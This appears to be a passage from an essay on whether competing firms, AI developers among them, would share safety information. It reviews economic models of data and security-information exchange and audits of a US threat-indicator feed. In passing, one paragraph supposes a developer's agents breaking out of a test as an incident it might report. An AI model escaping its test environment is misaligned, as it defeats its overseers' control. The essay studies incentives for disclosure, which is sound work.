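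Even this rule does not bring about sharing in the demand example, where two firms that pool their forecasts earn less than two that don't. Currarini and Feri compare how much a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price with how much the firm's own extra unit lowers it. Pooling is profitable if the ratio of the first to the second is below 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of firms. The ratio is 1 for identical products and lower for more distinct ones. The threshold is two thirds for two firms and one third for five, so a larger group needs more distinct products to be sure that pooling is profitable.

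Smaller agreements can succeed where an industry-wide pool fails. In *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri (2007) let firms share in pairs and find that some sharing can then survive in equilibrium. Their later survey explains why this can happen when firms' forecasts tend to err in the same direction. Two firms that compare forecasts learn something about what the outsiders have probably seen, while the outsiders learn nothing about them. This advantage grows with the number of firms left outside. Two AI developers might therefore have reason to share their market forecasts, but that reason would weaken as others joined.

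### Swapping training data

A forecast only helps a rival choose its price or output more accurately. Most of the information described in the first section, such as a method for training a safer model, can make the rival's product better or cheaper to provide. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) models this kind of information, using the example of taxi companies that train scheduling software on their trip data.

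A firm with *n* data points has a cost per unit of *a* + *b*/*n*^β. More data brings the cost down toward *a*, quickly if β is near 1 (an easy learning problem) and slowly if β is small (a hard one). Two firms decide whether to pool all their data, and the swap happens only if both expect higher profits from it. Let γ measure how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Under quantity competition, a firm agrees if

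(2 − γ) × (its own cost reduction) > γ × (the rival's cost now − its own cost now).

The right-hand side reflects the cost advantage that the firm gives up. It is negative for the firm with less data, which therefore always agrees to swap. The firm with more data agrees only if its rival contributes enough data. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the rival must hold more than a third of the combined data. This threshold rises to about 41 percent as the products become identical. Under price competition, it is about 35 percent for γ = 0.5 and approaches one half as the products become identical, so that only firms with equal amounts of data would swap. Firms are more willing to swap when the learning problem is harder. With β = 0.5, the one-third requirement falls to about 31 percent.

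If the firms can bargain over how much data each contributes, the smaller one shares all of its data and the larger one may share only a fraction. For example, if the larger firm has ten times as much data and data has only a small effect on costs, it shares about 0.2 percent of its data when β = 1 and γ = 0.5. Tsoy and Konstantinov also simulated markets with three and four firms, in which the largest firm proposes a group first and any invited firm can refuse. Average group size fell as products became more similar and as the learning problem became easier.

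Like a trade association's quid pro quo rule, the requirement of mutual agreement means that a firm gets its rival's data only if it shares its own. Without this requirement, the profit formula implies that nobody would share. Withholding would be the dominant strategy, because a firm that shared its data would lower its rival's costs and get nothing in return. Receiving the rival's data would make the firm even more reluctant to share, because it would have lower costs and sell more, and a firm that sells more loses more when it strengthens a competitor. One-sided sharing decisions are therefore strategic substitutes.

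The model leaves out reputation and legal limits, which could matter a lot to an AI company. Still, it suggests that a developer with a large collection of jailbreaks may have little commercial reason to exchange it for a small one, even if a smaller rival makes a generous first contribution.

### Sharing security information

The economic model closest to AI safety is about computer security. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, in which companies tell one another about weaknesses in their systems and attempts to break in. Nineteen large technology companies announced one in January 2001. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) uses this model to examine whether competitors would have a commercial reason to share such information.

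Gal-Or and Ghose's model has two firms and two stages. In the first stage, each firm chooses how much to invest in security (*t*) and what fraction of its security information to share (*s*). In the second, the firms set their prices. Gal-Or and Ghose solve the second stage first, because a firm deciding what to share has to foresee how its rival will then price.

The number of units that firm *i* sells, when its rival is firm *j*, is

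*qᵢ* = *aᵢ* − *b*₁*pᵢ* + *b*₂*pⱼ* + *Bᵢ*.

Here *aᵢ* is the firm's basic demand, *b*₁ is the number of sales it loses when it raises its own price by 1, and *b*₂ is the number it gains when its rival does so. The closer *b*₂ is to *b*₁, the more easily customers switch. The last term contains everything to do with security:

*Bᵢ* = *tᵢ* − *h tⱼ* + *d tⱼsⱼ* − *Lᵢ*.

The firm's own investment reassures its customers, and its rival's investment draws some of them away (the *h* term). Information from the rival makes the firm's protection more convincing and so increases its sales (the *d* term). This increase is larger if the rival has invested more, because the rival then has more information to share. The firm receives this benefit whether or not it shares anything.

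*Lᵢ* is the leakage cost, the sales the firm loses because the information it shares may get out. The danger was not imaginary. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a software company that broke with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, because it believed the centre had passed its reports to possible competitors. They offer an example of a leakage cost that, with simpler letters for the constants, is

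*Lᵢ* = *u sᵢ*² − *v sⱼ*² − *w sᵢsⱼ*, with *u* greater than *v* + *w*.

The cost rises faster and faster as the firm shares more. It falls when the rival shares, because customers who hear about the rival's break-ins may switch to the firm. Because of the *w* term, each further piece of information also costs less to share if the rival is sharing too.

Shared information also affects the cost of security. If one firm reports that a certain firewall keeps failing, the other can avoid buying it. In the main model, this saving reduces a fixed cost, which does not depend on how much the firm sells.

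### Why a firm would share in this model

In the second stage a firm's revenue is *b*₁ times the square of its price, so it earns more when it can charge more. Sharing pushes its price down through leakage, which drives away some of its customers. But sharing also raises the rival's sales, because the information is useful and because some customers move to the rival after a leak. A rival with more demand charges more and is less likely to undercut the firm, so the firm can charge more as well. Gal-Or and Ghose call this reason to share the strategic effect.

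If investment stays fixed and the leakage cost has the form above, the best fraction for the firm to share is

*sᵢ* = [*b*₂*d tᵢ* + *w*(2*b*₁ + *b*₂)*sⱼ*] / (4*b*₁*u* − 2*b*₂*v*).

With the invented values *b*₁ = 1, *b*₂ = 0.5, *d* = 1, *t* = 2, *u* = 1.05, *v* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.4, the formula becomes *sᵢ* = (1 + *sⱼ*)/4. A firm shares a quarter of its information if its rival shares nothing, and half if its rival shares everything. If both start by sharing nothing, each moves to 0.25, then to about 0.31, then to about 0.33, and they settle at one third.

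The rival's choice enters the formula only through *w*. If *w* were zero, the firm would share a quarter whatever its rival did. In the full model, the rival's choice also affects the firm's sharing through investment. When the rival shares more, security becomes cheaper for the firm to improve and each customer becomes more profitable, so the firm invests more. It then has more useful information to give, which strengthens its sharing's effect on the rival's price. Sharing and investment reinforce each other, both within a firm and between the two firms, provided that *h* is small enough.

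Both firms in this example share something from the start, unlike most firms in the five-firm chain, which would not move until another had. This follows from an assumption stated in the 2004 version of Gal-Or and Ghose's paper, that a firm's first small piece of information costs nothing to share because the leakage cost begins at zero and rises slowly. The lowest and highest equilibria in the example are the same, so there is no low level of sharing in which the firms could be stuck. Complementarity's only effect is to increase what they share from a quarter to a third.

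Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, because a rival's price cut then does more damage and is worth more to prevent. In the example, raising *b*₂ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases sharing from a third to about 58 percent. Larger firms also share more. Each improvement in security affects more sales, so they invest more in security, which gives them more reason to share. But firms that choose separately share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the amount that would be best for firms and customers together is higher still.

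The order in which firms join also matters. When one firm commits first and its rival sees this before choosing, the first firm shares more than it would if both chose at once, because it knows its sharing will lead the rival to share more. In the example, with investment still fixed, the first firm shares about 64 percent and the second about 41 percent, compared with 33 percent each when they choose at the same time. Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that both firms earn higher profits this way. But in the example the second firm's price rises about eight times as much as the first firm's, because the second firm receives more information than it gives, so each firm would prefer the other to go first.

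The main result can reverse in an extension of the model where some security costs grow with sales, as when a company pays an outside provider according to the size of its business. If shared information lowers these costs, the rival spends less on each sale and can cut its price, which weakens the reason for sharing. When the saving per sale is large enough, the firms' choices can become strategic substitutes, meaning that a firm shares less when its rival shares more. This is closer to the models in the next section, in which firms free-ride on one another's security information.

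The extension also helps to explain why Tsoy and Konstantinov find that firms with similar products are less willing to share, while Gal-Or and Ghose find that they are more willing. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, shared data lowers the rival's cost per unit, so the rival competes harder, which hurts the sharing firm more when their products are similar. In Gal-Or and Ghose's main security model, shared information brings the rival more customers without making them cheaper to serve, so the rival raises its price.

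### Do AI developers fit the assumptions?

Gal-Or and Ghose wrote about firewalls and break-ins and made no claim about AI developers. The comparison that follows is an extrapolation from their model and is not based on data about AI companies' prices or sales.

Warnings about weaknesses are better candidates for complementarity than methods for making safeguards cheaper to run, because they don't reduce a rival's cost of providing each answer. A developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak can retrain its model once, and an early warning saves it the same amount however many customers it has. Other protections run every time someone uses the model, such as a second model that checks each answer before the user sees it. If a developer shared a way to halve the cost of these checks, its rivals could provide every answer more cheaply and lower their prices.

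The model also assumes that shared information brings new customers into the market. When a firm shares, its rival gains sales through the *d* term in the demand equation, but no term takes those sales from the firm. The assumption could hold for AI if hospitals or banks are staying away until they trust the technology in general. But if two developers are bidding for the same bank, and shared safety work makes the rival's model acceptable to it, the sharer may lose the contract. In the numerical example, neither firm would share anything if more than a quarter of the demand its information brought the rival were taken from its own. The general limit is *b*₂/(2*b*₁), which is always below one half. Established developers with overlapping customers could easily exceed it, and this assumption is probably the weakest point in applying the model to them.

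The *d* term also requires that a firm's customers value its rival's information. The buyers in the original setting include companies like Citibank and Lockheed Martin, which can find out whether a security vendor belongs to an exchange. A large customer of an AI developer can likewise find out that the developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but not what other members tell the developer. The benefit would then have to come from real improvements in the product, which would be small if the developers test similar models and keep finding the same flaws. Gal-Or and Ghose note that their results depend on the two firms' information not being interchangeable. If news of shared incidents made customers more nervous about AI as a whole, *d* would be negative, and both firms in the model would share nothing.

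Whether a leak harms a developer less as others share more probably depends on the kind of information. A developer that is alone in describing how its agents broke out of a test may look more careless than its rivals. If three rivals have described similar failures, a fourth account attracts less attention, and a positive *w* represents this effect. But a developer whose training method leaks loses a lead over its rivals, and the loss is no smaller because one of them has given away a method of its own. Even for incidents, *w* could be negative, since a leaked file of failures at five companies might bring in regulators who would have ignored a single case.

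The strategic effect works only if rivals use their gains to raise prices. An AI developer might instead use them to build its next model faster, and a firm that expected this would have less reason to share. When the effect does occur, it raises an awkward legal question, because companies would be sharing safety information partly to keep prices up. Gal-Or and Ghose want the law to let exchanges coordinate on security while forbidding agreements on price. Their mechanism needs no such agreement, and Vives argues that sharing is not in itself evidence of collusion, since it is often profitable for firms acting independently. A cautious company lawyer may still see a legal risk.

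Starting to share probably also has a fixed cost. Before a developer sends anything to a competitor, its lawyers have to approve the arrangement and its engineers have to decide what is safe to send, and most of this work is the same for one report as for fifty. In the example, sharing the best amount raises a firm's price by about 0.033 if its rival shares nothing, and by about 0.059 if its rival shares a third. If the fixed cost lies between the profits from these two increases, there are two equilibria: both firms share a third, or neither shares. The game is then a Stag Hunt like Game C, and if one firm shares, the other will too.

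A first mover can have this effect only if the other developer sees what it has committed to. A public promise to report every serious incident would meet this condition. A private exchange mostly would not, because an outsider can see who has joined but not how much each member contributes. The first mover would also have to accept that its rival may gain more from the move than it does, or be large enough not to mind.

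## Why might firms take shared information and give none back?

A firm that receives warnings from a rival may decide to look for fewer weaknesses itself. In Gal-Or and Ghose's main security model, however, a rival's information also brings in customers, so the firm invests more. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) leave out customers and assume that the rival's information replaces some of the firm's own work. Each firm then wants the other to share but has no reason to share its own information.

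### Shared information as a substitute for effort

Each of the two firms in this model would lose an amount *L* if an asset such as its customer records were breached. The chance of a breach falls as the firm's own security spending, *x*, rises, and as *y*, the part of the other firm's spending that reaches it as shared information, rises. Each firm chooses the *x* that minimises its spending plus its expected loss from a breach.

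In the simplest case, the information another firm shares from a dollar of its security spending protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending would. A firm that would spend 10 by itself, but receives information worth 4, can cut its spending to 6 and be just as secure.

In other cases, sharing can make a firm either more secure or less secure. Suppose that *L* is 100 and the chance of a breach is 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)). Without shared information, the firm spends 9 and has a 10 percent chance of a breach. If *y* is 3, it spends 4, yet the chance falls to 5 percent. But Gordon and colleagues also give an example in which the chance is *e*^(−*x*² − 2*x*)/(*y* + 1). Without shared information, the firm then spends 1.70 and has a 0.185 percent chance of a breach. If *y* is 1, the information halves the risk at any level of spending, but the firm cuts its spending to 1.56 and its risk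 rises slightly, to 0.194 percent.

The results differ because a firm stops spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. That reduction depends on how much risk remains and what proportion of it the extra dollar removes. In the first example, an extra dollar removes about 10 percent of the remaining risk when the firm spends 9 and about 20 percent when it spends 4, so a firm that has cut its spending stops only when less risk remains. In the second example, an extra dollar removes a smaller proportion when the firm spends less, so the firm stops while more risk remains.

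The firm saves money in both examples, and Gordon and colleagues prove that it always does if someone can enforce the sharing. But the two firms together spend too little, because neither counts the benefit of its spending to the other. In one example, the firms spend a total of 18 without sharing and about 13 with it, but about 15 would minimise their joint costs. The calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders. If AI developers tested their models less because rivals were sending them warnings, the companies could be better off while the public faced more risk.

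Firms that can choose how much to share have a direct incentive to withhold information. In the simplest case, described earlier, two firms each want protection worth 10, and each can share either half of what it learns or nothing. The table shows how much a firm has to spend.

| | Other firm shares half | Other firm shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares half | 6.67 | 10 |
| Firm shares nothing | 5 | 10 |

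If both firms share, each spends 6.67 and gets the rest of its protection from the other. If one stops sharing, the other has to spend 10. Half of that spending still benefits the firm that stopped, so it needs to spend only 5. Withholding lets it spend less because its partner spends more and it benefits from half of the increase.

A firm's gain from sharing is therefore zero if the other withholds and −1.67 if the other shares, which makes the choices strategic substitutes. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share. A firm whose partner withholds is actually indifferent, because sharing costs nothing in their model, but even a small cost of writing a report would lead it to withhold. One firm sharing first can't start a cascade in this model, because it gives the other a reason to withhold.

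Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing organisation could charge each member for the other's actual losses and pay each a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then want to minimise the two firms' combined cost. The organisation would need to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, which they acknowledge is an extreme case.

### Five firms that meet once

Firms may also withhold information because disclosure itself can hurt them. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, hold security spending fixed and study only the decision to disclose. Each of *N* firms in a sharing agreement either reports everything or conceals something. A full report takes staff time and may damage the firm's reputation or share price. It may also help a competitor avoid an attack that would have driven the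 competitor's customers to the firm.

In the paper's simplest example, a firm gains *G* from every other firm that shares and pays *L* if it shares itself, where *L* now means the cost of disclosure. With five firms, and invented values of *G* = 2 and *L* = 3, the payoffs are these:

| Other firms that share | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the firm shares | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
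| Payoff if it withholds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The gain from sharing is −3 in every column, so withholding is the dominant strategy. All five firms withhold and earn nothing, though each would earn 5 if they all shared.

In the general version of the model, a firm can earn some trust by disclosing, perhaps more when many other firms also disclose. This could make the firms' choices strategic complements, but the model assumes that a firm always loses more by disclosing than it gains, so no firm would share, as in Game B.

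Firms that keep finding the same flaws also have less to offer one another. If a fifth firm's report would add only 0.5 to the payoff of each of the other four, or 2 in total, but reduce its own payoff by 3, the group would do better without the report. A low proportion of contributors is therefore not always a sign of harmful free-riding.

### The threat of exclusion

A firm that expects to need its rivals' information again has a reason to contribute now if they can cut it off for withholding. Whether this threat works depends on how much the firm values future payoffs. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower if the rounds are far apart or the firm doubts that the arrangement will last.

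If all five firms share in every round, each earns 5 a round, which is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, or 5/(1 − δ), today. A firm that withholds earns 8 in the current round. If the others notice and permanently stop sending it information, it earns nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as withholding if 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, so δ must be at least 3/8, or 0.375. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ *L* / ((*N* − 1)*G*),

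which is the cost of disclosure divided by the benefit of everything the other firms send.

With monthly exchanges, ordinary impatience would not lower δ anywhere near 0.375. A slow response is a bigger problem. If the other firms take four rounds to notice that a firm is withholding information, it collects 8 four times before they exclude it, and δ must be at least 0.78.

The size of the group matters too, because a smaller group has less to withhold from a member that breaks the agreement.

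| Firms in the group | Payoff to each if all share | Smallest δ that sustains sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −1 | None |

Suppose δ is 0.6. Four or five firms can then sustain sharing, but three cannot. If two of five members leave for unrelated reasons, the threat of exclusion is no longer enough to keep the other three sharing, so they stop too. In a single round, a firm would lose 3 by sharing, however many others shared. Repetition can thus make firms' participation complementary, and it also makes such a collapse possible.

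Firms can exclude a free-rider only if they share privately, since anyone can read a public report. If the information is public, the other firms can punish a withholder only by going silent themselves, and each then loses 5 a round. If it is private, they can expel the withholder and continue as a group of four, and each loses only 2. But they may be tempted to readmit a valuable member, and a firm that expects this has less reason to fear expulsion.

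Repeated play does not guarantee sharing either. As in a Stag Hunt, a firm that expects the others to withhold information still does best to withhold its own. The threat of exclusion can keep an existing exchange going, but firms must first start one.

### When nobody can verify the reports

The argument so far assumes that firms know who withheld information. In practice, a developer could report three minor incidents and omit a serious one, and its rivals would still consider it a member in good standing. If nobody can tell a full report from a partial one, what a firm shares doesn't affect how the others treat it later, so withholding is its best choice in every round, however patient the firms are.

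Making reports compulsory does not solve this problem. Barreto, Reinert and colleagues (2023), in *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing*, model two competing insurers that must estimate the cost of claims from cyberattacks. Each can pay to improve its data. In some cases, both insurers would do so if they could keep the data to themselves, but at most one would if a law made them share. Barreto and colleagues also cite a study of Swedish companies' mandatory incident reports from 2020, which found the economic information in them incomplete and sometimes hard to interpret.

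Naghizadeh and Liu assume that an assessor can judge each firm's honesty, detecting withholding with probability α and wrongly accusing an honest firm with probability ε. The assessor might, for instance, find a flaw that an honest firm had not noticed in its own systems.

A simple rule shows how much these errors matter. Suppose that the five firms expel anyone who fails an assessment, and that a new firm takes the expelled member's place, so the group stays the same size. Let *V* be the value of membership to an honest firm. It earns 5 now and survives to the next round with probability 1 − ε, so *V* = 5 + δ(1 − ε)*V*. Withholding for one round saves it 3, but raises its chance of expulsion by α − ε. It therefore shares only if δ(α − ε)*V* is at least 3, which works out as

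δ ≥ 3 / (3 + 5α − 8ε).

With perfect assessments (α = 1, ε = 0), the threshold is still 0.375. It rises to 0.48 if assessments detect 80 percent of withholding and wrongly accuse 10 percent of honest firms, and to 0.83 if they detect 60 percent and wrongly accuse 30 percent. If they detect 60 percent and wrongly accuse 40 percent, the threshold exceeds 1, so even the most patient firms would withhold. An honest firm would expect to be expelled soon anyway, so membership would not be worth protecting.

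Naghizadeh and Liu prove that a better scheme can work even with assessments this poor. In this scheme, an independent monitor, such as a government body or a research group, publishes its assessment of every firm after each round. The firms can then respond to a bad assessment without expelling anyone, by shifting future benefits from the suspect to the others. For example, the suspect might have to keep reporting for a while when the others do not. Wrongful accusations still happen, but they harm the group much less because other firms gain what the accused firm loses. Sufficiently patient firms can then come close to the payoffs of full sharing.

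In their example with two firms, if the monitor suspects only one, that firm must lose future benefits with a present value of *L*/(α − ε), where *L* is the disclosure cost, and the other firm gains the same amount. If the monitor suspects both, neither loses anything. When *L* is 3, the penalty is about 4.3 if α is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, but 15 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. A firm will accept a penalty of 15 only if it expects to gain more than that from staying in the agreement, so a poor monitor works only for very patient firms.

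Without a monitor, each firm must judge the others' security from what it can observe. These private assessments may conflict, and a firm that punishes a rival can't be sure that anyone else will join in. Naghizadeh and Liu show that a platform on which members announce their assessments after every round can solve this problem for groups of three or more. The group ignores a firm's own announcements when deciding how to treat that firm, so it gains nothing by lying. Patient firms can again come close to full sharing.

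AI developers could make such assessments by testing one another's public models and asking why a rival had not reported a flaw that the tests revealed. But the argument that firms would announce their assessments honestly is fragile, because it leaves them indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A firm that would win customers if the group punished a competitor has a motive to accuse it falsely. Naghizadeh and Liu also assume that assessments cost nothing, and leave open how patient firms must be for a given level of accuracy.

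### How many members contribute?

Early figures suggest that companies shared little through sector exchanges. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their companies told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said they notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Many of these companies may not have belonged to a centre, so the survey does not show how members behaved. Joining and reporting were both voluntary, and Gordon and colleagues describe the evidence on what members shared as largely anecdotal.

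The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) is much better documented, because Congress required audits every two years. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, launched AIS in 2016. Companies and public bodies that sign up receive a free, automatic feed of threat indicators, such as the internet addresses that attackers use, whether or not they share any indicators of their own.

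*DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that only 2 of 188 participants contributed indicators in 2017 and only 9 of 252 in 2018. The auditors called the shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information. Of the 17 participants they consulted, 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them.

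A free-riding model predicts this pattern, but free-riding may not be the only cause. Some participants told the auditors that they had technical problems or needed training in how to send information back. CISA had no dedicated staff for AIS in 2017 and 2018, and the programme's manager spent only a fifth of her time on it in 2018. In Naghizadeh and Liu's model, such difficulties would be part of the cost of sharing, and better software might reduce them without any threat of exclusion.

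DHS OIG, in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives the later history.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The totals depend heavily on single contributors. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing because of security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. In 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on data from its customers. That year it supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the feed open to all participants.

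The agency's departure does not seem to have led other contributors to stop. If its 9 million indicators all date from 2021, everyone else supplied about 0.9 million that year, 0.8 million in 2022 and 1.1 million in 2023. These figures are rough, but a collapse among the other contributors would still show in them. The departure also cannot explain the largest fall in participation, from 304 to 150, which happened a year before it.

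Participation fell by another third in 2023, and some members may have left because the feed had become less useful. But DHS OIG blames CISA for doing too little to recruit participants, and SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that CISA moved AIS to a new version in March 2022, which may have disrupted some connections. The effect of the private platform is equally hard to interpret, because participation rose from 88 to 105 the year it arrived, but the other contributors still supplied only one or two million indicators.

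These figures have limits. DHS OIG could not verify CISA's indicator counts for 2019 and 2020 (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022). Participants can also receive AIS data through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center or a commercial product, so the number of direct connections understates how many organisations use it. Indicator counts also don't measure usefulness, since a useless internet address and a warning that stops an attack each count as one indicator.

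AIS also doesn't show whether the threat of exclusion would make firms share, because participants lost nothing by staying silent. With hundreds of participants on the feed, one more contribution would have made little difference to anyone's decision to stay. In the Frontier Model Forum's much smaller exchange, members could more easily notice that one of them had sent nothing, though they would still struggle to tell whether a report was complete.

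## Will rivals exchange ideas honestly, and how far will the ideas travel?

The threat of exclusion works poorly when a firm can give its rivals a partial or false report without anyone noticing. *Conversations Among Competitors* (Stein, 2007) offers a reason for honesty that does not depend on detection. In Stein's model, two rivals take turns improving an idea, and each can improve it only after hearing the true version. A firm that misleads its rival therefore loses the improvement that the rival might have sent back. Stein had in mind executives in Silicon Valley and fund managers who seem to exchange tips with their competitors. When the model is extended to longer chains of firms, the most valuable ideas travel the least.

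### A conversation between two firms

Firm A starts with an idea that lowers the cost of making a product, and can tell firm B or keep quiet. If A tells B, B has a probability *p* of thinking of an idea that builds on the first, and then faces the same choice. If B shares its idea, A has the same chance *p* of adding a third, and so on until one of them has nothing to add. Either firm can also pass on a false version of an idea at a tiny cost. The other firm discovers that the false version is useless only after the conversation is over.

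Each new idea is worth less than the one before. After *n* ideas, the product costs βⁿ times the most customers will pay for it, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If customers will pay at most 100 and β is 0.95, the product costs 100 to make before anyone has an idea, so nobody earns a profit. The first idea lowers the cost by 5, to 95, and the second lowers it by 4.75, to 90.25. The closer β is to 1, the more slowly the ideas lose value.

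The two firms compete for only some of their customers. Let θ be the share of each firm's customers who could buy from either firm. A firm charges its other customers the full price and keeps the whole cost saving as profit. For the customers they have in common, the firms undercut each other until only the one with lower costs can make a profit, which is the difference between the two costs. If their costs are equal, neither earns anything from these customers. Writing *h*(*n*) = 1 − βⁿ for the saving after *n* ideas, a firm with *a* ideas whose rival has *b* ideas earns, per customer,

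(1 − θ) × *h*(*a*) + θ × (*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*), or 0 if this is negative).

Stein proves that honest exchange can't be an equilibrium if each firm can think of its ideas without hearing the other's, even if the conversation could go on forever. A firm that passed on a false idea would gain a cost advantage and lose nothing, because its rival would keep sending ideas of its own. Repeated play, which sustained sharing in the last section, doesn't help here because the rival discovers the lie too late to respond.

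If each idea depends on the one before, a firm that lies gets nothing useful back. Keeping quiet has the same effect and saves the trouble of inventing something, so the real choice is between honesty and silence. Let *v* be the saving from the firm's latest idea. Sharing it costs the firm θ*v*, which is its advantage over the customers it has in common with its rival. In return, there is a probability *p* that the rival adds an idea worth β*v*, a probability *p*² that the firm can then add one worth β²*v*, and so on. The expected value of all these later ideas is

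*v* × (*p*β + (*p*β)² + (*p*β)³ + …) = *v* × *p*β/(1 − *p*β).

Both firms will know the later ideas, so a firm profits from them only on the fraction 1 − θ of its customers that it has to itself. It therefore shares if (1 − θ) × *p*β/(1 − *p*β) is at least θ, which simplifies to

*p*β ≥ θ.

Honest exchange is easier when the firms compete for fewer customers, when each is more likely to build on the other's ideas, and when new ideas keep their value. With β = 0.95 and *p* = 0.5, the firms can sustain a conversation if they share at most 47.5 percent of their customers. The condition is the same for the tenth idea as for the first, because the advantage of keeping an idea secret and the expected value of later ideas shrink in the same proportion.

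The condition makes honest exchange possible but doesn't guarantee it. With an overlap of 10 percent and a price of 100, sharing the first idea costs A 0.50 per customer. If A expects B to reply honestly, sharing also brings in an expected 4.07, for a net gain of 3.57. If A expects B to keep any improvement to itself, A loses 0.50 by sharing. The firms' choices are therefore strategic complements, and staying silent is also an equilibrium, so the game resembles the Stag Hunt in the first section.

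### Passing an idea to a third firm

Stein then places many firms in a line. Each firm talks only to its neighbours and shares a fraction θ of its customers with each. When A and B run out of ideas, B can start a new conversation with C, and C can later start one with D.

B has more to lose than A, which gave away one idea in the hope of hearing another. If A and B have built up *k* ideas between them, the latest contains all the earlier ones, so sharing it would give C all *k*, and B could still expect only the next idea in return. The table shows B's costs and expected gains per customer, with the same values of β, *p* and θ as before.

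| Ideas B already has | Cost to B of telling C | Expected gain from the new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 3.67 |
| 6 | 2.65 | 3.15 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 4.01 | 2.57 |

B shares with C when B has six ideas or fewer and keeps quiet when it has seven or more. A firm in the middle of a conversation would still share its seventh idea, because its partner already knows the other six.

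The general cut-off, which Stein calls k∗, follows from setting the cost equal to the gain. With prices back at 1, telling C costs B θ(1 − βᵏ), its whole advantage over the customers they have in common. The later ideas bring B an expected (1 − θ) × βᵏ × *p*(1 − β)/(1 − *p*β). The two are equal when

βᵏ = θ(1 − *p*β) / [θ(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − β)].

In the example the right-hand side is 0.7, so k∗ is log 0.7 divided by log 0.95, or 6.95.

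The same reasoning gives the expected number of further conversations. When a firm tries to add to an idea, it either succeeds and makes the idea more valuable, or fails, which ends the conversation and sends the idea to the next firm in line. On average, (1 − *p*)/*p* failures precede each success. With *p* = 0.5, that is one failure per stage of development. Firms would still pass the idea on at six stages, so the expected number is six.

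| *p* | θ | Cut-off k∗ | Expected ideas after the first conversation | Expected further conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.95 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 17.86 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.35 | 2 | 1 |

The rows with θ = 0.1 are Stein's own examples, and the last row applies his formula to closer competitors. When firms are better at building on one another's ideas, they are willing to pass on more developed ones, but they also reach the cut-off in fewer conversations. The ideas end up better, but fewer firms hear them on average. When the overlap is 40 percent, a firm passes on an idea only if no one has improved it. Half of all ideas then stay with the first two firms, A and B, because those firms improve them at least once.

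Minor ideas can therefore spread to many firms while valuable ones stay with a few. Stein remarks that the ideas travelling furthest may be little better than gossip. In the chain of five developers described earlier, each firm that shared made the next more willing to share. In Stein's chain, by contrast, a successful conversation makes the next one less likely, so sharing tends to stop just as it becomes most useful.

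Arranging the firms in a line also makes sharing look easier than it would be among firms that all compete with one another. B doesn't mind if C tells D, because B has already lost its profit on the customers it has in common with C and has no customers in common with D. If D were also B's rival, telling C would be riskier.

### Blast furnaces and pumping engines

This prediction is hard to check because a firm that keeps a valuable idea secret usually leaves no record of it. But historians have found several industries in which rivals exchanged technical ideas for years. *Collective invention* (Allen, 1983) uses its title term to describe rivals who openly release what they have learned about a technology and build on one another's results.

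His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. A firm that built a blast furnace to a new design told others how well it worked, through engineering societies, technical journals and plant visits. The next firm to build one took the design a little further. Furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet tall, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from 600 to 1,400 °F, which greatly reduced the fuel they needed. Nuvolari, in *Collective Inventions*, reports that Cleveland made 275,000 tons of iron in 1854, or 9 percent of British output, and 2 million tons in 1873, or 30 percent. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from sharing, but a contemporary, Eugene Schneider, credited openness and said that districts with habits of secrecy seldom advanced quickly.

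Allen found it puzzling that firms would help possible new competitors, since better furnaces would bring down the price of iron. He suggested that firms may have wanted recognition, may have been unable to keep their designs secret, or may have profited from openness in special circumstances, such as when better furnaces raised the value of the local iron mines. It is less clear what ended the practice.

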